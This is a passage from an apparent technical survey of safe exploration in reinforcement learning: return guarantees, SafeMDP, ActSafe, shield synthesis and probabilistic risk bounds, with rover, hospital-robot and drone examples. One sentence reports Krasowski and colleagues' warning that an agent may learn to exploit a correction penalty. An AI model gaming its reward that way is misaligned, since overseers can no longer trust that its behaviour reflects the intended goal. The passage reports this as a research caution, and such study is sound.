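where E_β is the average over the belief. The same π_r has to serve for every environment in the belief. Otherwise the definition would accept a trip to a place with two exits, one of which leads home and the other to a dead end, when the agent has no idea which is which. A way back exists in either case, but the agent cannot be sure of taking it.

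Checking this condition exactly is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in general unless P = NP. The proof encodes 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause has three entries and is satisfied if at least one of them is true. The environment has three states for each clause, one per entry, and the agent can leave a state only if its entry is true. To get home, the agent must pass through one state of every clause. The belief gives all assignments equal probability, so a policy that leaves home and waits at the far end has a nonzero chance of returning if and only if some assignment satisfies every clause.

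Moldovan and Abbeel instead enforce a stricter condition that is easy to compute. The agent plans in the average environment, with transition probabilities p, but pays a penalty for every action whose effect is uncertain:

σ(s, a) = Σ over s′ of E_β[ min(0, P(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a)) ].

They prove that the probability of return in the average environment, plus the expected sum of these negative terms, is a lower bound on the true probability under the belief. In the door example, each push has a penalty of −½. The robot needs two pushes on average in the average environment, so the bound is 1 − 2 × ½ = 0. The true probability is one half, so the bound is valid but very cautious.

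The algorithm first finds the return policy with the best bound. It then finds the exploration policy that gathers the most information while keeping the bound on return at or above 1 − ε. Linear programming solves both problems, and the agent plans again after every step.

In the main experiment, a simulated rover spent 15,000 steps exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars divided into 20-metre squares. It could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater and never get out. The table gives the reduction in the entropy of the rover's height map, a measure of how much it learned.

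| Required probability of return | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| none | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The unconstrained rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that had to meet the 0.98 requirement only in the average environment did as badly, which supports the objection to relying on best estimates.

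The 0.98 guarantee covers one plan, not all 15,000 steps, because the algorithm takes the current state as the new home each time it plans. If 35 plans in a row each carried the full 2 per cent risk independently, the rover would have less than an even chance of still being able to get back to where it started.

### Why returnability is not a property of traces

A safety property is a set of traces, so each run satisfies or violates it independently of other runs. Whether the agent could have returned, however, depends on possible futures that it did not take.

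A comparison of two buildings shows that no set of traces expresses "the robot can always return". In both, the robot starts at home and may step into a corridor and stay there for any length of time. In the first building it may also go back, but in the second the door locks behind it. A set expressing the property would have to contain all the traces of the first building, where the robot can always return, but not all the traces of the second, where it cannot. This is impossible because every trace the second building can produce is also a trace of the first.

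Branching-time logics can express this requirement because they describe the tree of possible futures instead of a single line. In computation tree logic, it is written AG EF home, which means that at every step of every path, some path leads home. *Proving Possibility Properties* (Lamport, 1998) showed how to handle such requirements in linear-time logic when the system is fixed. Every finite beginning of a run must have a continuation that the system allows and that reaches the goal. The definition of a bad prefix, by contrast, also counts continuations that the system can never produce.

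For a fixed system, the requirement then becomes an invariant. In a deterministic MDP with known transitions, searching backwards from home finds every state from which the agent can return. If the labelling function marks these states "returnable", the requirement is G returnable. Lamport's completeness proof uses the same step, replacing "the goal is always possible" with the invariant that the goal is some finite number of steps away. The "returnable" label, like irrecoverability, depends on the transition function.

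When transitions are random and the risk bound is above zero, even a known set of states is not enough to ensure safety. Suppose an action has a 10 per cent chance of ending in a dead end and otherwise changes nothing. The probability that the agent can return is 0.9 after one use and 0.81 after two, and it falls towards zero as the agent repeats the action. Moldovan and Abbeel use a similar example to argue that safety is a property of policies, not of states or actions.

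### SafeMDP: known movements, unknown hazards

An agent that can always return may still break a safety rule, as a contaminated robot does when it drives into the ward and out again. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) requires both a way back and a safe value in every state visited. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, works in finite MDPs whose transitions are deterministic and known. The agent does not know the safety function g, which must stay at or above a threshold τ, and it can take a noisy reading of g only in its current state.

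To estimate g elsewhere, the agent uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. A kernel specifies how strongly the values at two states are related, and the relation is usually stronger for nearby states. After each reading, the process gives every state a mean μ(s) and a standard deviation σ(s). The agent expects g(s) to lie within √β σ(s) of the mean, where β sets how cautious it is. It keeps the overlap of all the intervals it has computed for a state, which runs from l(s) to u(s).

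SafeMDP also uses a Lipschitz constant L, the most that g can change per unit of distance d. The safe set starts as a given set of states and grows in rounds:

1. The algorithm certifies a state s if some state s′ already in the safe set has l(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ τ.
2. It admits a certified state to the safe set if the agent can reach it in one step from the current safe set and can get back there through certified states.
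3. Among the admitted states, it looks for those where a reading as high as u(s) would certify something new, and picks the one with the widest interval.
4. The agent takes the shortest safe path to that state, reads g and updates the Gaussian process.

The algorithm stops when no such state has an interval wider than a chosen accuracy.

The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the agent completes the whole run without visiting a state where g is below τ. It also guarantees, with the same probability, that after a finite number of readings the safe set contains every state that any algorithm could certify at the chosen accuracy, and no state outside the region that is truly safe, reachable and returnable.

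The theorem assumes that:

- the starting set is not empty, all its states are safe, and the agent can travel between any two of them within the set;
- g has the Lipschitz constant L;
- the squared norm of g in the function space belonging to the kernel is at most a known number B, where a small norm means a smooth function;
- the noise is bounded and averages zero given the history;
- β grows with the number of readings t as 2B + 300γ log³(t/ε), where γ is the most information that t readings can give about g.

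If all the intervals are correct, then g(s′) is at least l(s′), and g(s) is at least g(s′) − L·d(s, s′), so every certified state has g(s) ≥ τ. The route check ensures that the agent can always keep moving without leaving the certified states.

### A safe set growing along a corridor

Suppose a robot is at position 0 in a corridor with positions one metre apart, the threshold is 0, and L is 1 per metre. For simplicity, suppose also that a reading gives g to within 0.1 and that the robot can infer g at other positions only through L.

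| Position | True g | Lower end after a reading | Farthest position certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.3 | not visited | |
| 6 | −0.4 | not visited | |

The reading at position 0 certifies position 2, because 2.4 − 2 = 0.4 is above the threshold. The robot adds position 1 to the safe set immediately and position 2 a round later, once position 2 is one step from the set. Further readings let the robot reach position 4, where 0.6 − 1 is negative, so it cannot certify position 5 and the safe set stops growing. Position 5 is safe, but the robot could learn this only by going there.

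Now suppose the robot can roll down a step from position 3 to position 4 but can't climb back up. The reading at position 3 still certifies position 4 as safe, but the robot has no other way back, so it doesn't admit position 4 and stays at position 3 or below.

The result depends heavily on L. If the designer sets L to 2, the reading at position 0 certifies only position 1, the reading at position 1 certifies nothing new, and the robot stops. If the designer sets L to 0.25, which is too low for this corridor, the first reading certifies position 6 as well, and the robot may drive to it.

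The robot can judge a position before visiting it because g is smooth. Without a limit on how fast g can change, a reading at one position would give no information about the next, and the robot could check for a hazard only by entering it. L and the kernel supply the outside knowledge that García and Fernández considered unavoidable. For the wheeled robot near a stairwell, g would have to measure something that changes gradually, such as the distance to the edge, because "has not fallen" changes all at once.

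### The rover again, and the constants behind the guarantee

Turchetta and colleagues also tested their method, SafeMDP, on a 120 by 70 metre area of Martian terrain divided into one-metre squares. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but they cautiously set the safety threshold at 25. Because safety depended on the slope between two squares, they treated each move as an extra state with its own safety value. In 525 rounds, SafeMDP explored over 80 per cent of the safely reachable area without making an unsafe move.

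A version without the check on return routes soon reached a state with no safe path onwards. Another version kept that check but ignored the slope threshold. It calculated from the known transitions that every square was reachable, crossed the rim of a crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move, as did random exploration. A version that went to the most uncertain safe state, even if a reading there could not enlarge the safe set, stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area.

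In the experiment, Turchetta and colleagues fixed β at 2 instead of using the β for which the theorem holds. The theorem's β includes the factor 300 log³(t/ε), which with ε = 0.05 is already above 8,000 at the first reading and generally makes the intervals too wide to be useful. They aimed for safety in each round rather than over the whole run. With β at 2, the interval extends 1.41 standard deviations either way, and a normally distributed value falls below it about 8 per cent of the time. They also tuned the kernel's settings and used the intervals directly, without L, to decide which moves were safe.

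This shortcut is common in methods descended from SafeOpt, the algorithm that SafeMDP extends. SafeOpt tunes a system's settings and can try any setting next, so it doesn't have to plan routes between them. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) tested β = 2 on 100 random functions of known norm and found that the true function could fall outside the confidence intervals, in which case SafeOpt could make unsafe choices.

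Better formulas have since made the theoretical intervals narrow enough to use, but they still require the bound B. *PACSBO* (2024) points out that the agent becomes overly cautious if the bound is too high and can become unsafe if it is too low. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), nobody can currently ensure safety in practice if it depends on such a bound. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates the bound from data and proves the resulting algorithm safe. Any such estimate needs further assumptions, because finitely many readings cannot rule out a narrow dip between them.

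### When the agent doesn't know where its actions lead

SafeMDP assumes that the agent knows the dynamics and must learn the hazards. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024; published at a 2025 conference) instead assumes that the agent knows the cost of every state and action, such as 1 for a collision, and must learn the dynamics. These may be random, and the states may be continuous.

ActSafe keeps a set of dynamics models that fit the data and a set of policies judged safe. It rates a policy by its expected cost under the worst of these models, and admits new policies that are close enough to one already rated safe. In the first phase, it runs the safe policy expected to visit the situations where the models' predictions are most uncertain. As the data rule out models, the worst case improves and the set of safe policies grows. The agent starts pursuing reward only after this phase.

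With probability at least 1 − ε, the expected total cost stays within a budget d in every episode, and after finitely many episodes the agent finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can safely reach. The proof assumes a starting set of safe policies, Lipschitz dynamics and costs, normally distributed noise, and a bound on the norm of the dynamics. Smoothness has the same role as before, but now lets the agent judge a policy before running it.

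This guarantee is weaker than SafeMDP's in two respects. First, it limits only the average cost, so a budget of 0.1 with a cost of 1 per collision allows an average of one collision in ten episodes. A single run cannot violate a limit on an average, so the requirement has no bad prefixes. Second, the agent starts each episode afresh, so someone or something has to bring it back, and ActSafe doesn't check that it could return by itself.

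On two small control tasks with Gaussian-process models, ActSafe explored for ten episodes without any unsafe behaviour, while a version that relied on the average model was unsafe. For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks and allowed 200,000 steps of initial data collection without penalising unsafe behaviour. Violations still occurred afterwards, but much less often than with the other methods.

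*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) restored the return condition for an agent that doesn't know its dynamics and is never reset. Each plan must obey the state constraints and end in a known safe set under every model that fits the data. Under at least one of those models, it must also pass through a situation the agent knows little about. If the real system follows that model, the agent collects data there, and if it doesn't, the agent learns from the difference where the model was wrong. The agent can replan before completing the trip back, as long as a safe return remains available.

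With probability at least 1 − ε, this agent obeys the constraints at every step. This guarantee requires the agent to start in a set of states where a known controller can keep it indefinitely under every plausible model, and to be able to steer between any two states in that set. To reach nearly optimal reward, it must also know the dynamics inside the set accurately from the start. The noise must be bounded, and the proof again requires a known bound on the norm.

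*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOOPER, the direct successor to ActSafe. SOOPER drops the separate exploration phase, so the agent pursues reward from the first episode, and the theory also bounds how much reward it loses while learning. A single backup policy replaces ActSafe's starting set of policies. This policy may perform poorly but must be safe under every model that is plausible at the outset. Before each action, the agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the backup policy. If the total reaches the budget, the agent switches to the backup policy.

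Wendl and colleagues trained a remote-controlled race car this way, using a backup policy from a simulator. In five repetitions, the car stayed within its cost budget throughout and ended with about twice the backup policy's reward. The theory still assumes known Lipschitz constants and a known bound on the norm, and the budget limits only the expected total cost. Wendl and colleagues list constraints on particular states and learning without resets as open problems. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* has a related gap. It handles random transitions, but its versions for continuous spaces and unknown objects don't yet include safe return.

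## Blocking unsafe actions with a known model, from 2015

SafeMDP, ActSafe and their successors learn about hazards or dynamics as they explore, and their guarantees depend on assumptions about how smoothly these vary. Engineers who already know what each action can lead to don't need such assumptions. They can compute the safe set before the agent starts and attach a shield that allows only actions that keep the agent inside it. The same construction extends the guarantee from invariants to every regular safety property.

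### From traffic lights to learning agents

Shields come from hardware design. Model checking can in principle prove that a circuit meets a requirement, but a complex design may be too large to check, and engineers may not have the source code of a component they bought from another company. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, proposed leaving the design alone and correcting its outputs while it runs. Their example is a traffic-light controller for a crossing between a highway and a farm road. The controller may be full of sensors and clever algorithms, but only three of its rules are critical:

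1. The two roads never have a green light at the same time.
2. Both lights are red when an emergency vehicle approaches.
3. Green never passes from one road to the other without a phase in which both lights are red.

The first two rules are invariants, and a table of permitted outputs is enough to enforce them. The third depends on which road had green last, so the shield needs an automaton with three ordinary states (highway green, farm road green, both red) and an error state.

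Bloem and colleagues require a shield to be correct, meaning that the design and the shield together satisfy the rules whatever the design outputs. They also require minimum interference, meaning that the shield changes an output only when it must, and as little as possible. Without the second requirement, a shield could keep every light red. Some earlier enforcement methods halted a faulty program or delayed its actions until they proved safe, but these methods don't suit a traffic light, which has to show something at every moment.

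The shield is built from the rules alone, so the same shield works for any controller. This suits a learning agent, whose policy can't be verified in advance because it changes with every update. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) adapted the idea to such agents, which required adding a model of the environment. The traffic shield didn't need one because its rules are about the lights, which it sets directly. A robot's rules are about where the robot ends up, but the shield controls only its actions.

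Alshiekh and colleagues write their safety properties in temporal logic and note that these are more general than safety in García and Fernández's survey, which is technically an invariance property. The ward rule is an example of this more general kind, and the shield construction automatically adds the memory it needs.

### The product and the safety game

The construction starts from the monitor automaton for the rule and an abstraction of the environment. The abstraction is a finite automaton that records which labels may follow which actions. It must accept every run the real environment can produce, but it may accept others, and it contains no probabilities. It can leave out anything irrelevant to safety, so it can be finite even when the real environment has infinitely many states.

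In one example, a robot moves between five places in a hospital. From the corridor, it can go to the waste bin, the disinfection station, the walkway or the ward. From the bin, it can go back to the corridor or onto the walkway, which carries it into the ward. From the station or the ward, it can only return to the corridor. The labels are "waste" at the bin, "disinfect" at the station and "ward" in the ward.

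The product of the two automata pairs each place with each monitor state, so five places and three monitor states give 15 pairs. If the robot moves to place s′ while the monitor is in state q, the next pair is (s′, δ(q, L(s′))), where δ is the monitor's transition table.

| Place | Monitor: clean | Monitor: contaminated | Monitor: violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | safe | safe | failure |
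| Bin | cannot occur | safe | failure |
| Station | safe | cannot occur | failure |
| Walkway | safe | irrecoverable | failure |
| Ward | safe | cannot occur | failure |

The monitor reads a location's label when the robot arrives, so some pairs cannot occur. For example, a robot at the bin is already contaminated. The ward now appears in both a safe pair and a failure pair, and which one applies depends on how the robot got there. If the pairs in the last column are labelled "violation", the ward rule becomes the invariant G ¬violation. The monitor never leaves "violation", so a program can merge the five pairs in that column into one and store 11 pairs instead of 15.

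To find the safe set, Alshiekh and colleagues treat the product as a safety game between two players. The system chooses actions, and the environment is assumed to always choose the worst outcome that the abstraction allows. The system wins if the run never enters a failure pair. The safe set is the winning region, which contains the pairs from which the system can always win.

A backward calculation finds this set. Let U₀ be the failure pairs, and repeat

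Uₖ₊₁ = Uₖ ∪ {pairs in which every action has at least one possible outcome in Uₖ}

until a round adds nothing. This stopping point is called a fixpoint, and the pairs left outside make up the safe set W. In the hospital, the first round adds (walkway, contaminated), whose only continuation is a violation. The second round adds nothing, because a contaminated robot at the bin can still return to the corridor.

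The shield permits an action if all its possible outcomes are in W. A clean robot in the corridor may go anywhere. A contaminated robot there may go to the bin or the station, but not to the ward or the walkway. At the bin, it may only turn back.

The main example in the 2018 paper is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and consumers draw 0 to 1 litres a second. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The monitor has six states and the abstraction has 100 water levels, which gives 600 pairs. The game also has one state for failure and one for behaviour the abstraction rules out, for a total of 602. The resulting shield blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres and the highest level the monitor accepts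 is 99.

### The fixpoint on a drone grid

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), an overview for a general computer science audience, illustrates the calculation with a delivery drone on a grid. Columns are numbered 1 to 6, and rows are lettered A to F from bottom to top. A southwest wind may push the drone off course. If the drone chooses north from cell 3A, it reaches 3B or, in a gust, 4B. If it chooses east, it reaches 4A or 4B.

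In an example simple enough to calculate by hand, a single building fills cells 5A to 5D, every other cell is open air, and the drone can choose only north or east. The table shows the round in which each cell joins the dangerous set.

| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | safe | safe | safe | safe | building |
| C | safe | safe | safe | round 1 | building |
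| B | safe | safe | round 2 | round 1 | building |
| A | safe | round 3 | round 2 | round 1 | building |

In round 1, cell 4A is dangerous because a gust can carry the drone into 5B whichever action it chooses. The same goes for 4B and 4C. Cell 4D stays safe because north from there leads to 4E or 5E, both above the building. Round 2 adds 3A, where either action may end in 4B, and 3B, where either may end in 4C. Round 3 adds 2A, where either action may end in 3B. Round 4 adds no cells. Cell 1A is safe because the drone can go north to 1B or 2B, but the shield blocks east there, since it may lead to 2A.

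The shield is strict because it ignores how likely gusts are. A drone in 2A that keeps choosing north hits the building only if a gust pushes it three times in a row, through 3B and 4C into 5D. If gusts came on one move in twenty, the chance would be 1 in 8,000, and the shield would still keep the drone out of 2A. Könighofer and colleagues concede that ignoring probabilities may be overly conservative. Other shields are less strict and allow a stated level of risk.

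### Why random exploration produces no bad prefix

The proof applies the earlier argument for avoiding irrecoverable states to the pairs in the product. Every pair in W has at least one action whose possible outcomes all lie in W, and the shield permits only such actions. A run that starts in W therefore never leaves it, even if the learner picks among the permitted actions at random. W contains no pair whose monitor state is "violation", and the monitor is in that state exactly when it has read a bad prefix. So no beginning of the run is a bad prefix, and by Baier and Katoen's result the safety property holds.

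The argument never mentions how the learner chooses. It covers an untrained network, a policy in the middle of an update and a learner that is trying to cause a violation. It does use several assumptions:

- The run starts in W.
- The abstraction includes every outcome that the real environment can produce. The probabilities may be unknown, and surplus outcomes only make the shield stricter.
- The shield reads the correct label at every step, which hidden states and faulty classifiers can prevent.
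- The rule is a safety property with a finite monitor.
- The shield checks every action before it takes effect, during training and afterwards.

The guarantee depends mainly on the second assumption. If the environment does something that the abstraction rules out, this counts as a win for the system in the game, and the guarantee no longer holds from then on. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield offers no protection against a state wrongly classified as harmless in the model.

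Alshiekh and colleagues also prove minimal interference. For every action that the shield blocks, they construct another environment that fits both the abstraction and everything the agent has seen so far. In that environment, taking the action creates a nonzero probability of a violation, no matter what the learner does next. Any shield that is safe in all environments matching the abstraction must therefore block the action too. This result depends on the abstraction. If the real walkway had a stop button that the engineers left out of their model, the shield would keep contaminated robots off the walkway unnecessarily, and the proof would still hold.

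### Blocking before or after the learner's choice

A shield can act before or after the learner chooses an action, and the safety proof covers both cases. In preemptive shielding, the shield removes the unsafe actions and the learner picks from the rest. In post-posed shielding, the learner picks any action and the shield replaces it if it is unsafe.

Preemptive shielding leaves the final choice of action to the learner, and several common algorithms have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions. Post-posed shielding needs no change to the algorithm, so it also works on a policy that has finished training, but it is difficult to decide what reward to assign to an action the shield rejects. One option is a penalty. The other is the reward that the replacement action earned, in which case the learner may keep proposing unsafe actions indefinitely because they are not penalized. Neither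 option guarantees a safe final policy, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

The choice of replacement action also matters, because an arbitrary one may interrupt what the agent was trying out. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent rank several actions, and the shield picks the highest-ranked safe one. The shield uses an action of its own only if all the ranked actions are unsafe.

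The shield and the environment together form another MDP, provided that the shield's way of choosing replacement actions stays fixed over time. An algorithm that converges to a best policy on every MDP therefore converges here to the best policy that the shield permits, as long as the learner also sees the shield's state. A ward robot that saw only its location would still be safe, but it might not learn the best route. The longer version of the paper by Alshiekh and colleagues (2017) describes an exception. For an invariant whose abstract state can be determined from the current label, the learner needs to see only the environment's state.

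The theorem transfers a convergence guarantee only if the learner already has one, so it does not guarantee convergence for neural-network learners that lack one.

### Shielded agents in experiments

Across the two versions of their paper, Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on six tasks.

| Task | Safety rule | Time to build the shield | Learning with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9 × 9 grid | no crashes; at most two consecutive steps on a bomb | 2 s | faster than without |
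| Robot on a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent | no crashes | 0.6 s | found the best path in one of four settings |
| Car driving round a block | no contact with walls | 2 s | faster, and no crashes |
| Water tank | no overflow or dry tank; three-second valve rule | under 1 s | reached the best policy sooner |
| Pac-Man | no contact with the ghost | under 7 s | cleared the maze from the first episode |
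| Seaquest, an Atari submarine game | surface before oxygen runs out; no needless surfacing | not reported | same score as without |

The bomb and valve rules depend on history, so these tests covered more than invariants. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. On the larger grid, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrected ones found the best path.

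The absence of violations is the least informative result, because the proof already implies it wherever the abstraction is right, and the abstraction was exact for the grids. The experiments also show that a shield need not slow learning down and often speeds it up, probably because the agent spends no time on episodes that end in a crash.

Könighofer and colleagues reached a similar result against an opponent. Their agent steers a drone that has to deliver a package without hitting buildings or a second drone. They modeled the second drone as trying to collide, so the guarantee holds however it flies. The agent received a reward for reaching its target, a penalty for each violation and a small penalty for every step. In 120,000 training steps, averaged over five runs, the agent with a preemptive shield had no violations. The article plots the unshielded agent's running total of violations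 on a scale that goes up to 1,500. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earn a similar reward, but the shielded agent needed only a fraction of the time, because the shield handled the hard part of the task, which was avoiding the second drone.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways of correcting an action in continuous control, which neither group had done. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, either drawn at random or supplied by a backup controller. Projection picks the safe action closest to the one the agent chose. Masking restricts the agent to safe actions from the start, like a preemptive shield. The two tasks were balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. Five learning algorithms, counting the discrete and continuous forms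 of one separately, each ran with ten random seeds.

All three methods prevented every violation, while the unprotected agents still had some after learning had converged. On the quadrotor, replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened least. Small numerical errors left projection's optimisation problem without a solution. Projection also tends to place actions on the edge of the safe set, so a few unsafe proposals in a row leave the agent little room. Masking did well on the pendulum but had mixed results on the quadrotor, where the permitted actions had to form a box around the centre of the action space.

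A penalty for each correction improved both replacement and projection, and raised their average reward above that of the unprotected agents. On the 15 × 9 grid, however, a penalty had kept agents from finding the best path. The two tasks are very different, and neither result supports a general rule. Krasowski and colleagues warn that the penalty may need careful tuning in other environments, or that an agent may learn to exploit it.

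### Larger and continuous models

The fixpoint calculation is linear in the size of the graph, but the graph grows exponentially with the number of variables. Thirty yes-or-no variables give more than a billion combinations, and the monitor multiplies that number. Krasowski and colleagues consider the 2018 method applicable only to small discrete state spaces. Könighofer and colleagues report that current shields handle environments with billions of states, but add that real applications may require far more. Whether a shield is practical therefore depends largely on which variables the engineers can leave out. A collision shield for a drone, for example, doesn't need the temperature or the delivery address, even if the learner does.

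Physical motion is continuous, so dividing it into cells introduces errors. The abstraction must include extra outcomes to cover these errors, which makes the shield stricter. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) avoids cells by proving a theorem about the equations of motion. The engineer writes a program that combines differential equations with a set of control choices, then uses a theorem prover to show that no sequence of these choices leads to a failure. Software derives two runtime checks from the proof. The controller monitor checks whether an action is among the choices proven safe, and the model monitor checks whether the last observed transition agrees with the equations.

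While the monitor finds that the model agrees with observed behavior, the learner must choose an action proven safe, and the theorem guarantees safety if the equations describe the environment accurately. When the monitor finds a mismatch, the proof no longer applies and the learner may try any action. Alshiekh and colleagues' method has no comparable response to a wrong model. However, the monitor detects a mismatch only after it has occurred, and the first one may already be fatal.

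Fulton and Platzer tested this on a car that follows another car and can brake, accelerate or hold its speed. They ran each learned policy from 12,848 starting states. After 100,000 training steps, ordinary Q-learning, which learns a value for each action in each state, crashed from 10,492 of those states, while their method crashed from none. When they disturbed the distance between the cars at random with 5 per cent probability, which breaks the assumption that the model is accurate, their method crashed from between three and seven states, depending on the length of training.

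The same experiment shows that a safer learner can still perform poorly. The car with the monitors lost touch with the leader in runs from 12,375 starting states and kept a steady distance in runs from only 473. Ordinary Q-learning kept a steady distance from 72 starting states, so the monitored learner did better, but neither had really learned to follow. The paper reports that the monitored learner fell behind less often, but its counts show the opposite, because most of the states that would have ended in a crash without the monitors now ended with the car far behind.

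### States with no safe action

A shield needs at least one action to permit. In a finite game, computing the fixpoint shows in advance whether it will always have one. If the starting pair is in W, the agent always has a safe action. If it is not, no shield can give an absolute guarantee, and Könighofer and colleagues say the practical solution is to lower the requirement. A modelling error can also take the agent out of W during operation. For that case they recommend a fallback such as braking, landing or taking the least dangerous action available. This limits the damage but does not restore the guarantee.

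In continuous spaces, engineers often write the rules by hand and ask a solver at each step for an action that satisfies them all. Two reasonable rules may then contradict each other in a state nobody anticipated. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call a shield proper if it can return a safe action whatever the observation and the contents of its memory. They write the rules in an extension of LTL with real-valued variables and check before deployment whether the rules are realizable, meaning that for every possible input, some action satisfies them. No algorithm can decide this in general, but they prove that it is decidable when the current values and the chosen action fully determine the next values that the rules refer to.

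Kim and colleagues test their shield on a wheeled robot that crosses an unknown room using distance sensors. With only the rules that prevent collisions, a robot with a poor policy stopped colliding but often moved back and forth until its time ran out. They therefore added a rule against repeating an action in the same position within a certain number of steps. They divide actions into cells and keep a record of recent ones, so a long memory combined with few cells can forbid every action. With a memory of 100 steps and three cells, the shield had no safe action left in 336 of 500 test episodes. With 30 cells this happened in none of the 500, but the realizability check showed that it still could.

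In the final tests, they applied rules that had passed the check to agents that had finished training. The table gives average rates over five sets of 100 runs for one well-trained agent, with and without its distance sensors.

| Shield | Trained agent: success | Trained agent: collisions | Agent without sensors: success | Agent without sensors: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 3% | 22% | 78% |
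| Collision rules | 87% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Collision and repetition rules | 90% | 0% | 47% | 1% |
| Both, choosing the safe action closest to the agent's own | 92% | 0% | 69% | 1% |

The repetition rule recovered some of the success lost to caution, and choosing the closest safe action recovered more. The remaining 1 per cent of collisions came from obstacles missed by the shield's distance sensors, which measure in only a limited number of directions. A proper shield always allows at least one action, but that action can still be unsafe if the shield's observations are wrong.

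Kim and colleagues note that the check may be too cautious, since it rejects rules that conflict only in states the shielded robot could never reach. The shield also has no guaranteed response time. If the search for the closest safe action takes too long, the program uses any action that satisfies the rules, but how long it takes to find even one of those is still an open problem.

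## Allowing a small risk of failure

The strict shield keeps the drone out of cell 2A because of a 1-in-8,000 chance of hitting the building. In many environments, no strict shield exists. A sensor or motor may fail at any step, and another aircraft may fly so erratically that no route rules out a collision. If the abstraction includes these events, the safe set is empty. Könighofer and colleagues consider it too optimistic to leave such faults out of the model and too pessimistic to assume that they always happen. They suggest modeling each fault with its probability and accepting a low risk of failure.

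### A condition on the policy

With a risk bound ε, the requirement on a policy π becomes

Pr under π (the trace has a bad prefix) ≤ ε.

Setting ε to 0 gives absolute safety again, because any bad prefix that an agent can produce has a probability above zero. This follows because the prefix is finite and each of its steps has a probability above zero.

For ε above 0, no set of traces expresses the requirement. Suppose a robot always crashes if it cuts a corner and never crashes if it goes round. One policy cuts the corner with probability 0.01 and another with probability 0.5. If ε is 0.01, the first policy meets the requirement and the second breaks it, although both can produce the same traces.

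A single run therefore can't refute the requirement, since even the first policy can crash, and a clean run doesn't rule out the second. Many runs give only statistical evidence. If 100 independent episodes include five or more crashes, either the risk is above 1 per cent or an event with a probability of at most about 0.3 per cent has occurred.

### Computing the risk

Each run still either has a bad prefix or doesn't, so the monitor automaton and its product with the MDP remain useful. Goodall and colleagues state the central result:

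Pr under π (the trace satisfies P) = 1 − Pr under π (the product reaches a failure pair).

The proof has three steps:

1. The monitor is deterministic, so each run of the MDP corresponds to exactly one run of the product.
2. The product moves with the same probabilities as the MDP, so corresponding runs are equally likely.
3. Because P is a safety property, a run violates it exactly when the monitor reaches "violation", which means that its counterpart reaches a failure pair.

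Goodall and colleagues add that some memoryless policy on the product achieves the lowest possible probability of failure, so the agent needs no memory beyond the monitor's state.

To calculate that lowest probability over a limited number of steps, let xₕ(s) be the lowest probability of failing within h steps from s, where s is now a state of the product. In a failure state xₕ(s) = 1 for every h. In all other states x₀(s) = 0 and

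xₕ(s) = min over a of Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · xₕ₋₁(s′).

The computation time grows linearly with the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon h. The table shows the recursion applied to the earlier drone grid, with a building in cells 5A to 5D and a gust on one move in twenty.

| Cell | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4A | 0.05 | 0.0975 | 0.1426 |
| 4B | 0.05 | 0.0975 | 0.0975 |
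| 4C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3A | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.00725 |
| 3B | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 2A | 0 | 0 | 0.000125 |

The strict shield treats all six cells as dangerous. With ε = 0.01, the drone may enter 2A, 3A and 3B, and only the three cells beside the building remain forbidden.

The numbers in this grid stop growing after three steps because the drone can fly past the building and out of danger. In other environments the risk never ends. If every step carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of failure, the total risk is about 10 per cent after 1,000 steps and 63 per cent after 10,000, and it approaches 100 per cent as the steps continue. In a finite MDP, an agent with a memoryless policy ends up, with probability 1, in a group of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. It can survive forever only if that group carries no risk. Over an infinite horizon, an agent can therefore take some risk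 on the way to an absolutely safe region, but such a region must exist.

For this reason, Könighofer and colleagues call an infinite horizon almost as conservative as absolute safety. They usually choose a finite one, such as the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure takes. However, an agent can satisfy a ten-step requirement and still be in an irrecoverable state at step ten.

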